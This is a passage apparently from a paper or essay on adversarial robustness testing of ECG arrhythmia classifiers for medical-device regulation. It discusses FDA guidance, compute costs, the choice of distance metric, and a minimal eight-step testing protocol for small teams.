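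The cybersecurity sections of the two FDA documents and the IMDRF draft set no distance metric, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so manufacturers have to choose and defend their own. The FDA's advice on ordinary performance tests is more specific and would suit attack tests too. In the 2025 draft, the agency recommends fixing the criteria for success in advance, justifying them clinically, hiding the test data from the developers, and reporting results by patient group, clinical site and recording equipment. Fixing the criteria in advance matters for attack tests because a manufacturer who had already seen the results could choose a perturbation budget at which the device looked safe.

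### Objections

The full protocol runs five attacks of 1,000 steps on each of 1,000 recordings, for a total of five million steps. At the 0.05 seconds per step that Chen and colleagues measured for their ECG network, this takes about 69 hours of processor time, which a device manufacturer can afford. A single attack that minimises Soft-DTW would take about 142 days, so it makes more sense to calculate DTW only for the finished examples. Cardiologists' time may well cost more than the computing, so they read only a sample.

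Nobody has agreed on a distance that matches clinical meaning, so any budget is arbitrary. Using several distances doesn't solve this, but it does show which conclusions depend on the choice of distance. If one classifier is more robust than another under all four distances, the lack of an agreed one matters little. If the ranking changes between distances, the tester should report that instead of calling one classifier more robust. The cardiologists' readings can also help to set budgets by showing, for each distance, how large a perturbation can get before diagnoses start to change.

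Some critics will say that no real attacker has full access to the network and the signal. For body sensors, an attack that succeeds with that access may still fail in practice. Ono and colleagues' ECG attack lost most of its success when they moved it from simulation to a real participant, and filters or linked leads might block other attacks entirely. Carlini and colleagues are therefore too confident, at least for body sensors, when they argue that a classifier that fails against Lp-limited attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though they accept that Lp-limited attacks don't match real threats well.

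Full-access tests are still worth running because a manufacturer can't count on keeping a network secret for the life of a device. The FDA's 2026 guidance distinguishes the weaknesses that security tests find from ordinary software faults. A manufacturer may leave an ordinary fault unrepaired if it is unlikely to matter, but an attacker can trigger a rare fault on purpose. A full-access test can't show how likely a patient is to be harmed, so a tester who wants to claim a practical risk needs a second test with the access that a real attacker would have.

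### A minimum version for small teams

A student or a small company can run a useful test with one classifier, one ordinary computer and one willing cardiologist:

1. Write down the harm, the attacker's access and the budgets in millivolts before starting.
2. Choose 200 test recordings from 200 different patients, none of whom appear in the training data. With one recording each, ordinary formulas for uncertainty apply. For a robust accuracy of 20%, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points either way.
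3. Run PGD from several random starts, plus one attack that doesn't use gradients, and double the number of steps once to see whether the results change.
4. Aim abnormal recordings at "normal" as well as running untargeted attacks.
5. Combine the attacks recording by recording at five budgets, and count missed arrhythmias and false alarms separately.
6. Measure L-infinity, L2 and smoothness for each successful example, and add ordinary noise of the same L2 size as a baseline.
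7. Ask the cardiologist to label 30 altered and 30 unaltered traces in random order.
8. Publish the settings, the code and a table with one row per recording.

At 0.05 seconds per step, two attacks of 1,000 steps on 200 recordings take under six hours of processor time, though an attack that doesn't use gradients may need many more queries. The clinical check is the weakest part, because even if the cardiologist finds no changed diagnosis in 30 altered traces, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Publishing one row per recording takes almost no effort and lets others recalculate the success rate with a different denominator, or add a stronger attack later and update the worst case.
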